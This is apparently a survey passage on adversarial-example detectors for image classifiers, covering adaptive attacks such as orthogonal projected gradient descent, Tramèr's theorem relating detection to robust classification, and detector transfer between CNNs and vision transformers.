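Most earlier adaptive attacks combined their two goals, a wrong label and a low detector score, in a sum weighted by λ. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) identify two ways this goes wrong.

One problem is perturbation waste, in which an attack may use part of its perturbation budget to push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 objective limited this waste by ignoring the detector once an image passed, but the attacker still had to choose how much weight to give the detector. A weight that suits the end of the search may not suit the beginning, and sometimes no single weight works throughout.

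The other problem is that the goals often conflict, so a step towards one undoes progress on the other. Suppose an image has only two pixel values. The direction (3, 4) lowers the classifier's loss for the wrong label fastest, and (0, −5) lowers the detector's score fastest. If the detector's direction has weight λ, the weighted sum is (3, 4 − 5λ), which makes progress on both goals only if λ is between 0.8 and 1.25. With λ = 2, the step (3, −6) moves the classifier back towards the correct label. The range of λ that works changes as the image changes.

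Bryniarski and colleagues propose two remedies. Selective gradient descent works on one goal at a time. If the classifier does not yet give the wrong label, the attacker lowers the classifier's loss, and otherwise lowers the detector's score. Orthogonal gradient descent does the same but first removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. If ℓ is the classifier's loss for the wrong label and s is the detector's score, the gradient for fooling the classifier becomes

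∇ℓ − (∇ℓ · ∇s / ‖∇s‖²) ∇s.

In the example, the step (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The new step still lowers the classifier's loss and, if it is small, barely changes the detector's score. Because the new step is shorter, the attacker makes slower progress, but conflict between the goals stops the attacker only where the two directions are exactly opposite.

They tested this on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. During training, Trapdoor, also called Honeypot, plants patterns in the classifier that attract attacks. It then flags inputs whose activations resemble those patterns. DLA uses the activations of dense layers. SID compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second network that receives a transformed version of the image. SPAM uses differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique developed to detect messages hidden in images.

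The table gives success rates in per cent at an FPR of 5%. An attack succeeds if the image gets a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector passes it.

| Detector | Designers' own tests, budget 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 2 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| DLA | at most 13 | 83 | 37.4 | 100 |
| SID | at most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 100 |
| SPAM | 3 | – | 98.8 | 100 |

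The Trapdoor and DLA teams confirmed that the images evaded their detectors. The SPAM result is a little less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the detector's final classifier with a small neural network. None of the four detectors works by modelling clean activations and flagging departures from them, so the results don't show whether detectors of that kind fail too. They do show that all four had seemed strong because they were tested against weak attacks.

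### Clean-data detectors under the same attack

Yun and colleagues ran the orthogonal attack on RLT, which combines Recovery Testing and Logit-layer Testing, and compared the results with those of BEYOND and the four detectors above. *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, the BEYOND paper, had already noted that attacks of this kind can break many leading defences. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent.

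| Detector | Budget 0.01, FPR 5% | Budget 8/255, FPR 5% | Budget 8/255, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75.40 | 33.70 | 80.77 |
| BEYOND | 88.38 | 13.80 | 48.20 |
| Trapdoor | 0 | 0 | 8.00 |
| DLA | 62.60 | 0 | 28.20 |
| SID | 6.90 | 0 | 1.60 |
| SPAM | 1.20 | 0 | 38.00 |

At a budget of 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, RLT did best, but the attack still succeeded on about two-thirds of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly. BEYOND did better than RLT at the smaller budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), so a ranking of detectors holds only for the budget at which it was measured.

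The figures for the four older detectors are exactly 100% minus the success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues published for their orthogonal attack, so Yun and colleagues apparently took them from there. The table's title gives CIFAR-10 as the dataset, but the SPAM result comes from ImageNet. The table also makes DLA look stronger than it is at the smaller budget, because its 62.60% comes from the orthogonal attack, while the selective attack would have reduced it to 17%. These problems make no difference at 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, where all four detectors score zero.

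RLT also did worse against a simpler attack. Yun and colleagues subtracted its weighted score from the classifier's loss and replaced the steps that block gradients with smooth approximations. Robust accuracy at 8/255 fell to between 20.72% and 23.39%, depending on the weight. The orthogonal attack is therefore not always stronger, and Bryniarski and colleagues themselves warn against applying it without adapting it to the detector.

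RLT's designers also measured how much the attacker's goals conflict. For 1,000 images on which ordinary PGD had succeeded, they computed the cosine between the direction that makes the classifier more wrong and the direction that lowers the Recovery Testing score. The cosine is 1 if the directions agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The median was −0.762, close to the −0.8 of the two-pixel example above, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of images.

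This is evidence that evading Recovery Testing makes the attack harder. But PGD had produced these images without taking the detector into account. On clean images, where an adaptive attack starts, the median was −0.031, so the goals barely conflicted. An attacker who pursues both goals from the start may take a path along which they conflict less.

Combining two scores helped against the orthogonal attack, where robust accuracy was 33.70% with the fused score and about 17% with Recovery Testing or Logit-layer Testing alone. A more robust classifier helped much more. When the classifier had been trained on adversarial examples, robust accuracy under the weighted attack was about 93%. The attacker then has to fool a harder target and hide the result from the detector within the same budget, though some of the improvement must come from the classifier alone.

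### Images that look more normal than clean ones

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) tests several detectors, each against attacks that directly try to lower its score. The confidence score is high when the classifier gives its top label a low probability. The energy score, −ln Σ exp(Z(x)ᵢ), is high when the classifier's scores Z(x)ᵢ for all labels are low. The paper also tests a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations, a logistic regression trained on activations, and its own verifier. The table gives AUCs in per cent and, for CIFAR-10, the share of successful adversarial images that passed the detector.

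| Detector | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, SVHN | AUC, STL-10 | Passed, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 16.17 | 11.83 | 100 |
| Energy | 1.92 | 7.00 | 1.16 | 99.27 |
| Confidence | 2.72 | 9.10 | 1.63 | 99.37 |
| Activation regression | 3.03 | 8.26 | 36.96 | 98.00 |
| Verifier | 79.10 | 80.80 | 79.86 | 57.23 |

An AUC of 0.55% means that in about 995 of 1,000 random pairs of one clean and one attacked image, the detector rates the attacked image as more normal.

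An attacker can evade detectors based on confidence or energy scores by pushing the wrong label's score higher, which makes the classifier more certain and lowers both detection scores. The goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector therefore don't conflict.

An attacker can also evade a detector that flags only large Mahalanobis distances by making an image's activations unusually close to the mean. Suppose a layer has 512 independent activations, each with a variance of 1. The squared distances of clean images then average 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Hardly any clean image is close to the mean in all 512 activations at once. If the attacker reduces an image's squared distance to 400, that distance is 3.5 standard deviations below the clean average, but the detector will still pass the image.

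A designer could also flag distances that are too small, which would catch these images. The attacker would then aim for a distance of 512 instead of the lowest one. Hosseini's attack on the odds test had already shown that attackers can get around this repair in a similar detector.

The full Mahalanobis distance, which includes correlations, might have been somewhat harder to evade than the simplified one, but an attacker can follow its gradient just as easily.

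### A verifier that trains on adaptive attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier is a second classifier that starts as a copy of the first. Its score is one minus the probability it gives to the first classifier's label, the same formula as PID's. During training, an attack alters images to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label, make the verifier stop giving the correct one, and make the activations resemble those of clean images from the wrong class. The verifier learns to label these images correctly, while another loss term keeps its answers on clean images close to the classifier's. Because it trains on attacked images, it is not a clean-data detector.

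The verifier had an AUC of 79.10% on CIFAR-10, far higher than the other scores' AUCs, but it still passed 57% of the adversarial images. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only 21.53% of them. The verifier had not trained on AutoAttack images refined to evade it, but its AUC on them was nearly the same as on PGD images. Both attacks used the same L∞ budget.

Training against adaptive attacks accounts for almost all of this. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing it lowered the AUC from 81.66% to 0.98%. Without it, the verifier stays close to the network it started from, and an attack that fools the classifier will usually fool a near copy too. Removing the term for copying clean activations raised the AUC from 79.10% to 83.24%, although the verifier then labelled fewer clean images correctly.

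*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes similar training as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the designer changes the detector's parameters to lower it. Nobody can solve the attacker's side exactly, so designers approximate it with an iterative attack such as PGD. The detector then learns to resist that attack and others like it.

Under a different kind of perturbation budget, an L2 attack like Carlini and Wagner's passed the verifier 95.63% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.53% on SVHN, but only 37.60% on STL-10.

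The size of the budget may explain much of the difference between datasets. The L2 limit was 3.0 for every dataset. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of only about 1.7. The L2 attack could therefore make much larger changes than those the verifier had trained on. If the STL-10 images had their usual size of 96 by 96 pixels, each had 27,648 values, and the same L∞ change has an L2 size of about 5.2, so the L2 attack had the smaller budget there. The 95% thus reflects both an unfamiliar type of change and a larger one, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

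### Evaluation mistakes that hid these failures

Tests can make a detector look strong for reasons that have nothing to do with the detector:

- The attack ignores the detector. At 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, RLT's robust accuracy was 99.27% against ordinary PGD and 33.70% against the orthogonal attack.
- The attack aims at a different score from the one the detector uses. When Yun and colleagues attacked Recovery Testing and measured Logit-layer Testing, robust accuracy at an FPR of 50% was 64.49%. When they attacked Logit-layer Testing itself, it was 46.48%.
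- The tester tries one attack, or one weight between the two goals, and treats its failure as a success for the detector. The selective attack beat DLA more than twice as often as the orthogonal one at the small budget.
- Nobody checks whether the attack works. A larger budget should help an attacker, as it did against RLT but not in the adaptive test of Layer Regression. An attack without gradients is another useful check, but only if it queries the detector. The SimBA test of RLT queried only the classifier, so it can't show whether RLT's own gradients had misled the other attacks.
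- The tester measures the detector and the classifier separately, instead of counting how many images get a wrong label, pass the detector and stay within the budget.
- The reported threshold is one that nobody would use. RLT's robust accuracy of 80.77% at 8/255 comes with an FPR of 50%, which means rejecting half of all clean images.
- All the attacks share one norm. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far had tested only L∞ attacks, their verifier would have seemed to generalise well to attacks it had not seen.

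## Is detecting adversarial examples easier than classifying them correctly?

Attackers who know a detector usually get past it, but that might only mean that nobody has found the right detector yet. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a limit on how much easier detection can be than correct classification, because one could turn a good enough detector into a robust classifier. Detection does look easier, since a detector only has to flag an altered image of a truck, while a classifier has to label it "truck".

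Tramèr begins with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. One defence is a plain classifier with a robust accuracy of 90% when no pixel changes by more than 4/255. The other can also reject inputs, and has a robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. Most researchers would doubt the first claim, because the best classifier of the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79% at 4/255. The second is harder to judge, since hardly any detector had remained unbroken long enough to serve as a comparison. Tramèr's theorem implies that the two claims are equally strong if computing time is ignored.

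### Robust risk when a system may reject

Let F be a classifier combined with a detector. For each input, F returns either a label or ⊥, which means that it rejects the input. Take a clean input x with the correct label y. F is robust on x at distance ε if

F(x) = y, and F(x̂) is y or ⊥ for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

Here d is any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as L0, L2 or L∞, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The robust risk with detection is the share of clean inputs on which F is not robust, and robust accuracy is one minus this share. For a classifier that cannot reject, the definition is the same without ⊥.

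Without the condition F(x) = y, a system that rejects every input would have a perfect score. The condition also makes this definition stricter than the usual robust accuracy at a fixed FPR, which counts only results on attacked inputs.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose F is robust on some share of inputs at distance ε. Tramèr builds a classifier G that never rejects and is robust on at least the same share at distance ε/2. It handles an input x̂ in three steps:

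1. Run F on x̂. If F returns a label, return that label.
2. If F rejects x̂, search the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that F does not reject, and return its label.
3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose F is robust at ε on a clean input x with true label y, and an attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If F gives x̂ a label, that label is y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If F rejects x̂, there is at least one point for the search to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and F does not reject it.

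The search may stop at another point x′ before it reaches x, but G will still return the correct label y. Since x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, x′ is within ε of x. F can only label such a point y or reject it, and the search skips the points that F rejects. On clean inputs, G copies every label that F gives, so it is at least as accurate as F.

Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 100 and F is robust to changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. If the attacker raises the pixel to 104 and F rejects it, G searches the values from 100 to 108. These are all within 8 of the clean value, so any that F accepts has the correct label, and F is sure to accept 100. If the attacker could raise the pixel to 108, G would have to search up to 8 steps in each direction, from 100 to 116, and F's robustness does not cover values above 108. G's guarantee therefore holds for only half of F's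 budget.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search in step 2 can be extremely slow. At 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which allows about 10²⁹³¹ images, and no known method is sure to find an accepted one quickly. But even an incomplete search can show a designer that the detector fails, because any accepted point with a wrong label that it returns for an altered test image is an adversarial example within ε.

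Some limits on robust classifiers hold however much computing time is available, and these carry over to detectors. For certain tasks, any classifier that is accurate on clean inputs must have a high robust risk at some distance ε. By the theorem, any equally accurate detector must have at least that risk at 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives this distance as ε/2, which doesn't follow from his theorem.)

### From a classifier to a detector

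The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the designer runs it on x̂ and searches for a point within ε/2 of x̂ that gets a different label. If there is one, the system rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label for x̂.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label y to every point within ε/2 of a clean input x. The system then accepts x and labels it correctly. If an attacker moves x to a point x̂ up to ε away, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, so it has the label y. The system accepts x̂ only if every point within ε/2 of x̂ has the same label as x̂. Those points include the midpoint, so if x̂ is accepted, it has the label y too. Tramèr states this for any distance metric, but the proof relies on a midpoint, which does not always exist under L0. For example, if an attacker changes three pixels, no image is within 1.5 pixels of both the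 original and the altered image.

This conversion lowers accuracy on clean inputs because the system accepts only inputs that are at least ε/2 from the nearest decision boundary. Its clean accuracy therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 becomes a system with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, but the system rejects or mislabels 21% of clean images.

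Certified classifiers make this construction practical because they come with a fast procedure for proving that the label stays the same within a given distance. The procedure sometimes fails for safe inputs, which are then rejected unnecessarily. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes two detectors based on classifier margins, and their false alarms rise steeply with the budget. On MNIST, both caught every attack. They flagged fewer than 3% of clean images at budgets up to 0.2, but about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. On ImageNet, they caught at least 98.8% of attacks and flagged up to about 55% of clean images at a budget of 1.0. An older detector in the same comparison flagged every clean image at budgets of 0.6 and above.

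### The audit of published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each, he took the reported result at distance ε and compared it with the best robust classifier he knew of at ε/2. Many papers gave only error rates, so he estimated

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (FPR + share of attacks missed + classifier's clean error).

For example, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues falsely flagged 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images, missed 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4, and protected a classifier with a clean error of 5%. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives the combined system a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies that an inefficient classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% at that budget. The implied accuracy could be higher, because the same image may be counted in two of these rates, for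 instance if the classifier mislabels a clean image that the detector also flags.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier better than any known. The table shows ten of the 14, all of which appeared in earlier sections.

| Detector | Images | Budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
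| LID | MNIST | L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Odds test | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
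| Yu | ImageNet | L∞ 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That is fair for Miller's detector and for Hendrycks and Gimpel's, but for Grosse's, Feinman's and Yu's the gap is two to seven points, which a somewhat better classifier would close. The sample also isn't random, because he left out papers that reported only an AUC, which can't be converted.

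Some claims were implausible even without the theorem. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues used an L2 budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often replace one digit with another.

The check can raise suspicion about a detector, but a weak detector can also pass it. The odds test passed because it implied only 66%, well below the 79% of the best classifier, yet Hosseini's attack had already reduced its detection rate to about 2%.

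### Checking recent claims

RLT, the detector by Yun and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 33.70% at 8/255 against the orthogonal attack, with a false positive rate of 5%. This figure doesn't follow Tramèr's definition, because they counted only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and did not count a flagged clean image as a failure.

Suppose the classifier labels 920 of 1,000 clean images correctly, which is typical of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The attack fails on 33.70% of them, or 310 images. The detector flags about 50 clean images, and if all of those are among the 310, only 260 remain. Robust accuracy by Tramèr's definition is between 26% and 31%. By the theorem, this implies an inefficient classifier with the same accuracy at 4/255, far below the 79% that an ordinary classifier reached in 2021.

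The claim is therefore plausible, but only because it is modest. By 2023, the best ordinary classifier had a robust accuracy of 66.56% at 8/255 without rejecting any inputs. That is more than twice what RLT achieved for an undefended classifier at the same budget. Against the weighted attack, which left RLT with as little as 20.72%, the converted figure is at most 19%. Unless stronger attacks have since lowered the older classifiers' robust accuracy, the best classifiers of 2026 are at least as robust as those of 2021 and 2023. Any progress since then widens the gap between RLT and the best classifiers, and also makes it easier for a new detector to pass Tramèr's check.

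RLT's result with an adversarially trained classifier, about 93% at 8/255, is closer to the limit. If that classifier labels 85% of clean images correctly, the converted figure is between 74% and 79%. If it labels 90% correctly, the figure is between 79% and 84%, which would match or beat the 2021 record at 4/255, a remarkable result for a network as small as ResNet-110. Yun and colleagues tested this combination with only three weights in the attack's objective and left stronger attacks on the detector to future work, so a weak attack seems the more likely explanation for the 93%.

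The verifier from *Learning to Verify* passes more easily. On CIFAR-10, attacks at 8/255 succeeded on at least 96% of the images tried, and 57% of the successful attacks got past the verifier. With a base accuracy of about 93% and an FPR of 5.55%, its robust accuracy by Tramèr's definition is between about 34% and 42%. This is again an upper limit, because each attack aimed at one chosen label and a real attacker could try every label.

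The verifier also shows how closely the two tasks are related, because it is a robust classifier that checks the predictions of a more accurate classifier.

### Objections

Tramèr's construction may be too slow to run in practice, so a detector could exist even if no practical robust classifier does. Tramèr replies that a lack of data, rather than computing time, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarially trained classifiers already label every attacked CIFAR-10 training image correctly, but they make errors on new attacked images. Schmidt and colleagues also proved for an artificial task that greater robustness requires more data, whatever the computing power. The constructed classifier G needs no more training data than the detector F, and uses its extra computing time only when it classifies an input. If unlimited computing time during classification doesn't make classifiers more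 robust, a very good detector would imply a breakthrough in classification too.

This argument is reasonable, but it rests on what current methods can do. Tramèr cites artificial tasks that only slow classifiers can perform robustly. He doubts that images are like this, because human vision copes with small changes quickly, but he leaves open whether more computing time could help. His results are therefore a good reason to distrust claims of near-perfect detection, but they don't refute them.

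Real attackers are also more limited than the theorem assumes. The theorem requires F to withstand every change within ε, including ones that no attacker would find. A detector that catches only oblivious attacks doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't turn it into a robust classifier. It could still be useful against attackers who don't know about it. Tramèr treats results against fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case, which is harsh on papers that made no worst-case claims. But a designer who defends a detector as useful against unaware attackers can't make claims about adaptive attacks on that basis.

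The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of attack. Researchers usually measure an adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, and this measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

The factor of two leaves room for detection to outperform classification. The best classifiers above reach 79% at 4/255 and 66.56% at 8/255, so a system that can reject inputs could gain about 12 points at 8/255 before it implied a new record. This gap is approximate, because the two classifiers may have used different training data. Results for certified defences suggest that rejection does let a system tolerate perturbations about twice as large at similar accuracy. A certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The classifier had 33% at 8/255, and the detector had 32% at 16/255. Tramèr warns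 that the theorem means less for certified defences, because checking every nearby point would certify any robust classifier, given unlimited time.

Tramèr's definition already counts every attack that the system rejects as a full success. It therefore accounts for one possible reason to prefer detection, that rejecting an input can be easier than classifying it correctly. The definition even favours detectors, because in practice an attacker who can force rejections at will still does some damage.

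The only part of the objection that still holds is that a designer can keep an accurate classifier and add a detector to it. On a balanced CIFAR-10 test set, the base classifier in *Learning to Verify* labelled 93.43% of clean images correctly, and the verifier 85.70%. Even if every false alarm were on a correctly labelled image, the combined system would get about 88% right, slightly more than the verifier alone. If the false alarms were mostly on images the classifier had mislabelled, the combined system could approach 93%.

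### Adapting to the inputs under attack

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combine rejection with transduction. In transduction, the designer sees the unlabelled and possibly altered test inputs before choosing a model, and the model only has to label those inputs. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error.

Their theory adapts Tramèr's converse, with thirds instead of halves. It assumes that a classifier is right everywhere within ε/3 of the point one third of the way from a clean input to its altered version. This point is 2ε/3 from the altered input, so the regions of radius ε/3 around the two points touch. If the classifier's label is also constant within ε/3 of the altered input, that label must be correct. If the label isn't constant there, the system rejects the input.

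The theoretical gain is in training data. Known bounds on the number of examples needed grow exponentially with the flexibility of the classifiers when the designer uses rejection alone, but only linearly when rejection is combined with transduction. But the designer doesn't know where the clean input was and so has to allow for every possible position, and a classifier that does this may not exist.

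The practical version trains adversarially on both the training images and the test inputs, then uses PGD to search for a different label near each input. If it finds one, it rejects the input. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a small ResNet-20, Palumbo and colleagues report 44.8% robust accuracy for adversarial training alone, 63.4% for adversarial training with rejection, 54.1% for the best earlier method using only transduction, and 73.9% for transduction and rejection together. The combined system rejected 20.8% of inputs.

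It is unclear how much rejection alone helps, because an adversarially trained model with rejection reached 63.4% in one experiment but 45.8% in another from the same paper, and the lower figure is hardly better than no rejection. Training on the test inputs also helped little, since leaving them out lowered the combined system's accuracy only from 73.9% to 72.5%. In these last two tests, the designer trained the final model with private randomness and the attacker had to train substitutes for it, so much of the gain may come from keeping the model hidden.

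Palumbo and colleagues note that 73.9% is below the 79% limit from Tramèr's check, and they call this limit a theoretical upper bound. But 79% is only the accuracy of the best classifier known in 2021, and Tramèr's proof assumes that the detector stays fixed while G searches around an input. A system that retrains on each batch only has to be right about the inputs in that batch, so passing the check is weaker evidence for such a system than for an ordinary detector.

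## Why a detector built for one network fails on another

The results so far assume that the target classifier stays the same. In practice, operators replace classifiers to gain accuracy or save computing time, and a detector that relies on activations then receives numbers from a different network. Architecture dependence means that a detector's performance depends on the backbone its designer built it around. It takes three forms, which call for different repairs:

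- **Incompatible input.** The detector can't process the new activations. ResNet-18 ends with 512 activations and MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, with 1,280, so a detector that expects 512 numbers can't run. The new network may also lack a component that the detector uses.
- **Lost separation.** The detector runs, but its score no longer separates adversarial from clean inputs.
- **Outdated design choices.** The designer can refit the detector to the new network, but the layers or statistics that worked before no longer suit it. Metzen and colleagues, for example, had to find the best layer for their subnetwork, and a new network means repeating that search.

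A detector can stop separating clean from adversarial images even if the new network gives the same outputs as the old one. Suppose a layer has two activations. On clean images, one averages 5 with a variance of 0.01, and the other averages 0 with a variance of 1. If the two units swap places, and the next layer's weights swap with them, the network gives the same answer to every image. But a Mahalanobis detector fitted before the swap now receives (0, 5) for a typical clean image instead of (5, 0). The squared distance is 5²/0.01 + 5²/1 = 2,525, so the detector flags the image. Retraining a classifier can have the same effect, because two training runs of the same architecture can order their units differently.

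### One classifier per dataset

Early comparisons couldn't isolate the effect of the network. In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors on four image collections, with a different classifier for each. MNIST and SVHN had six-layer convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 a slightly deeper one, and Tiny-ImageNet a DenseNet-201. When attackers had full access to the classifier but didn't know about the detector, feature squeezing caught an average of 95% of adversarial images on MNIST, 44% on CIFAR-10, 35% on SVHN and 29% on Tiny-ImageNet, with a false positive rate of about 5% on each. The images changed along with the network, and squeezing works best on MNIST's black-and-white digits, so the images probably explain much of the drop.

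In a second, more informative experiment in the review, Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a copy of each classifier and made adversarial images against the copy. On CIFAR-10, the copy differed from the original by one extra dropout layer. The table shows the share of BIM images that three detectors caught at a budget of 8/255.

| Detector | Images made against the protected classifier | Images made against the copy |
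|---|---|---|
| Feinman's density and dropout | 84% | 3% |
| LID | 88% | 4% |
| Feature squeezing | 9% | 54% |

The first two detectors were trained on attacks against the protected classifier, and what they learned hardly applied to attacks against a nearly identical network. Lu and colleagues had found a similar weakness in LID in 2018. Feature squeezing improved, perhaps because images made against another network lie less deeply inside the wrong label's region, so squeezing can undo the attack more often. The protected classifier stayed the same, so this doesn't test moving a detector to another network. But it suggests that an attack-trained detector can depend on a particular set of weights as well as on the architecture.

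### Moving a detector between convolutional networks

*GraphRectify* tests a detector on a classifier other than the one it was built for. The detector converts the activations from each of four stages of the classifier into 128 numbers. A graph module connects stages whose numbers are similar and mixes their information, and a small network then computes the probability of an attack. The designers train the whole detector on clean images and on PGD images made against the original classifier.

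When the classifier changes, they freeze the graph module and the final network. They train new converters for the new classifier's activations, again on clean and PGD images, and add a correction at each stage:

corrected vᵢ = vᵢ + 0.1 · tanh( Rᵢ(vᵢ, sᵢ) ).

Here vᵢ is the list of 128 numbers from the new classifier at stage i, sᵢ is the old classifier's list for the same image, and Rᵢ is a small trained network. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the correction changes each number by at most 0.1.

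The designers tested their method on moves from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2. They compared it with reusing the old detector directly and with training a detector of the same design from scratch. Four attacks with a budget of 8/255 targeted the classifier and the detector together. The table shows AUCs, averaged over moves and attacks, for different shares of the new training data.

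| Dataset | Direct reuse | Retrained, 1% | Transferred, 1% | Retrained, 10% | Transferred, 10% | Retrained, 100% | Transferred, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.336 | 0.867 | 0.826 | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.888 | 0.932 |
| STL-10 | 0.400 | 0.727 | 0.564 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.870 |
| SVHN | 0.161 | 0.771 | 0.903 | 0.830 | 0.947 | 0.821 | 0.954 |

Over all conditions, including shares of 5% and 25%, the transferred detector averaged 0.877 and the retrained one 0.840. With 1% of the data, which is only about 420 images on CIFAR-10 and about 90 on STL-10, the retrained detector did better on average, 0.789 against 0.764.

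Reusing the old detector directly on the new network gave AUCs below 0.5, so it tended to rate attacked images as more normal than clean ones. The designers conclude that the old ordering of scores did not carry over to the new network. But the attacks also tried to lower the detector's score, and such attacks can push a detector's AUC close to zero even on its own network. The tests included no attack that ignores the detector, so they can't separate the two causes.

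The MobileNetV2 result is even weaker evidence about the old detector, because the direct-reuse test passed the new activations through random, untrained converters wherever layer sizes differed. The AUC for the move to MobileNetV2 was 0.141. For the move from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, whose layers match in size, it was 0.444, close to chance.

Most of the gain over retraining comes from SVHN, where transfer averaged 0.938 and retraining 0.819. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10 together, retraining was slightly ahead, 0.850 against 0.846. The retrained detectors had little training on these two datasets, at most 100 updates of 128 images each. That is 12,800 images, less than a third of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the "100%" column doesn't show what a detector could learn from all the data. Limited training probably doesn't explain the gap on SVHN, because the retrained detectors there got up to 600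 updates and still scored well below the transferred ones.

It is also unclear whether the gain comes from reusing the old detector. When the designers removed the correction, or kept it without input from the old classifier, the average AUC was 0.819, lower than with retraining. The gain therefore depends on running the old classifier on every image alongside the new one. The attacks targeted the new classifier, so the old one may simply have provided a second reading of each image, as the auxiliary model does in Han's detector. A detector retrained from scratch on both classifiers' activations would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

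The correction treats the old classifier's numbers as constants, so no gradients pass through them. If the attacks used the same calculation, they did not account for how changes to the image affected those numbers, and a better attack might have lowered the 0.877. The paper doesn't say whether the attacks restored the missing gradients. The attacks also weighted the classifier and the detector equally throughout, although there may be no single weight that works for a whole attack.

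Running both classifiers also removes much of the benefit of switching to a smaller one. Transfer had its largest advantage over retraining in the move to MobileNetV2 (0.850 against 0.781), but someone who chose MobileNetV2 to save computing time would have to keep running the ResNet-18 as well.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

All the networks in *GraphRectify* are convolutional. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and updates the tokens in a series of blocks. Attention weights set how much each token takes from every other token. Many designs add a classification (CLS) token, which gathers information from the patches, and choose the label from this token alone.

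*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) compares its own detector with older ones on transformers. The table shows AUCs on CIFAR-10 for ViT-16, a transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The Patch-Fool attack changes four of the picture's 196 patches, with no limit on the size of the change.

| Attack | Feinman's density and dropout | LID | Feature squeezing | ViTGuard, attention | ViTGuard, CLS token |
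|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Sun and colleagues didn't test a convolutional network, so their results can't establish their conclusion that detectors designed for convolutional networks lose much of their performance on transformers. In Yun and colleagues' comparison, LID scored lower against both FGSM and PGD on a convolutional ResNet-110 with CIFAR-10 than it did in Sun and colleagues' tests. The attack budgets differed, but LID evidently doesn't always do better on convolutional networks.

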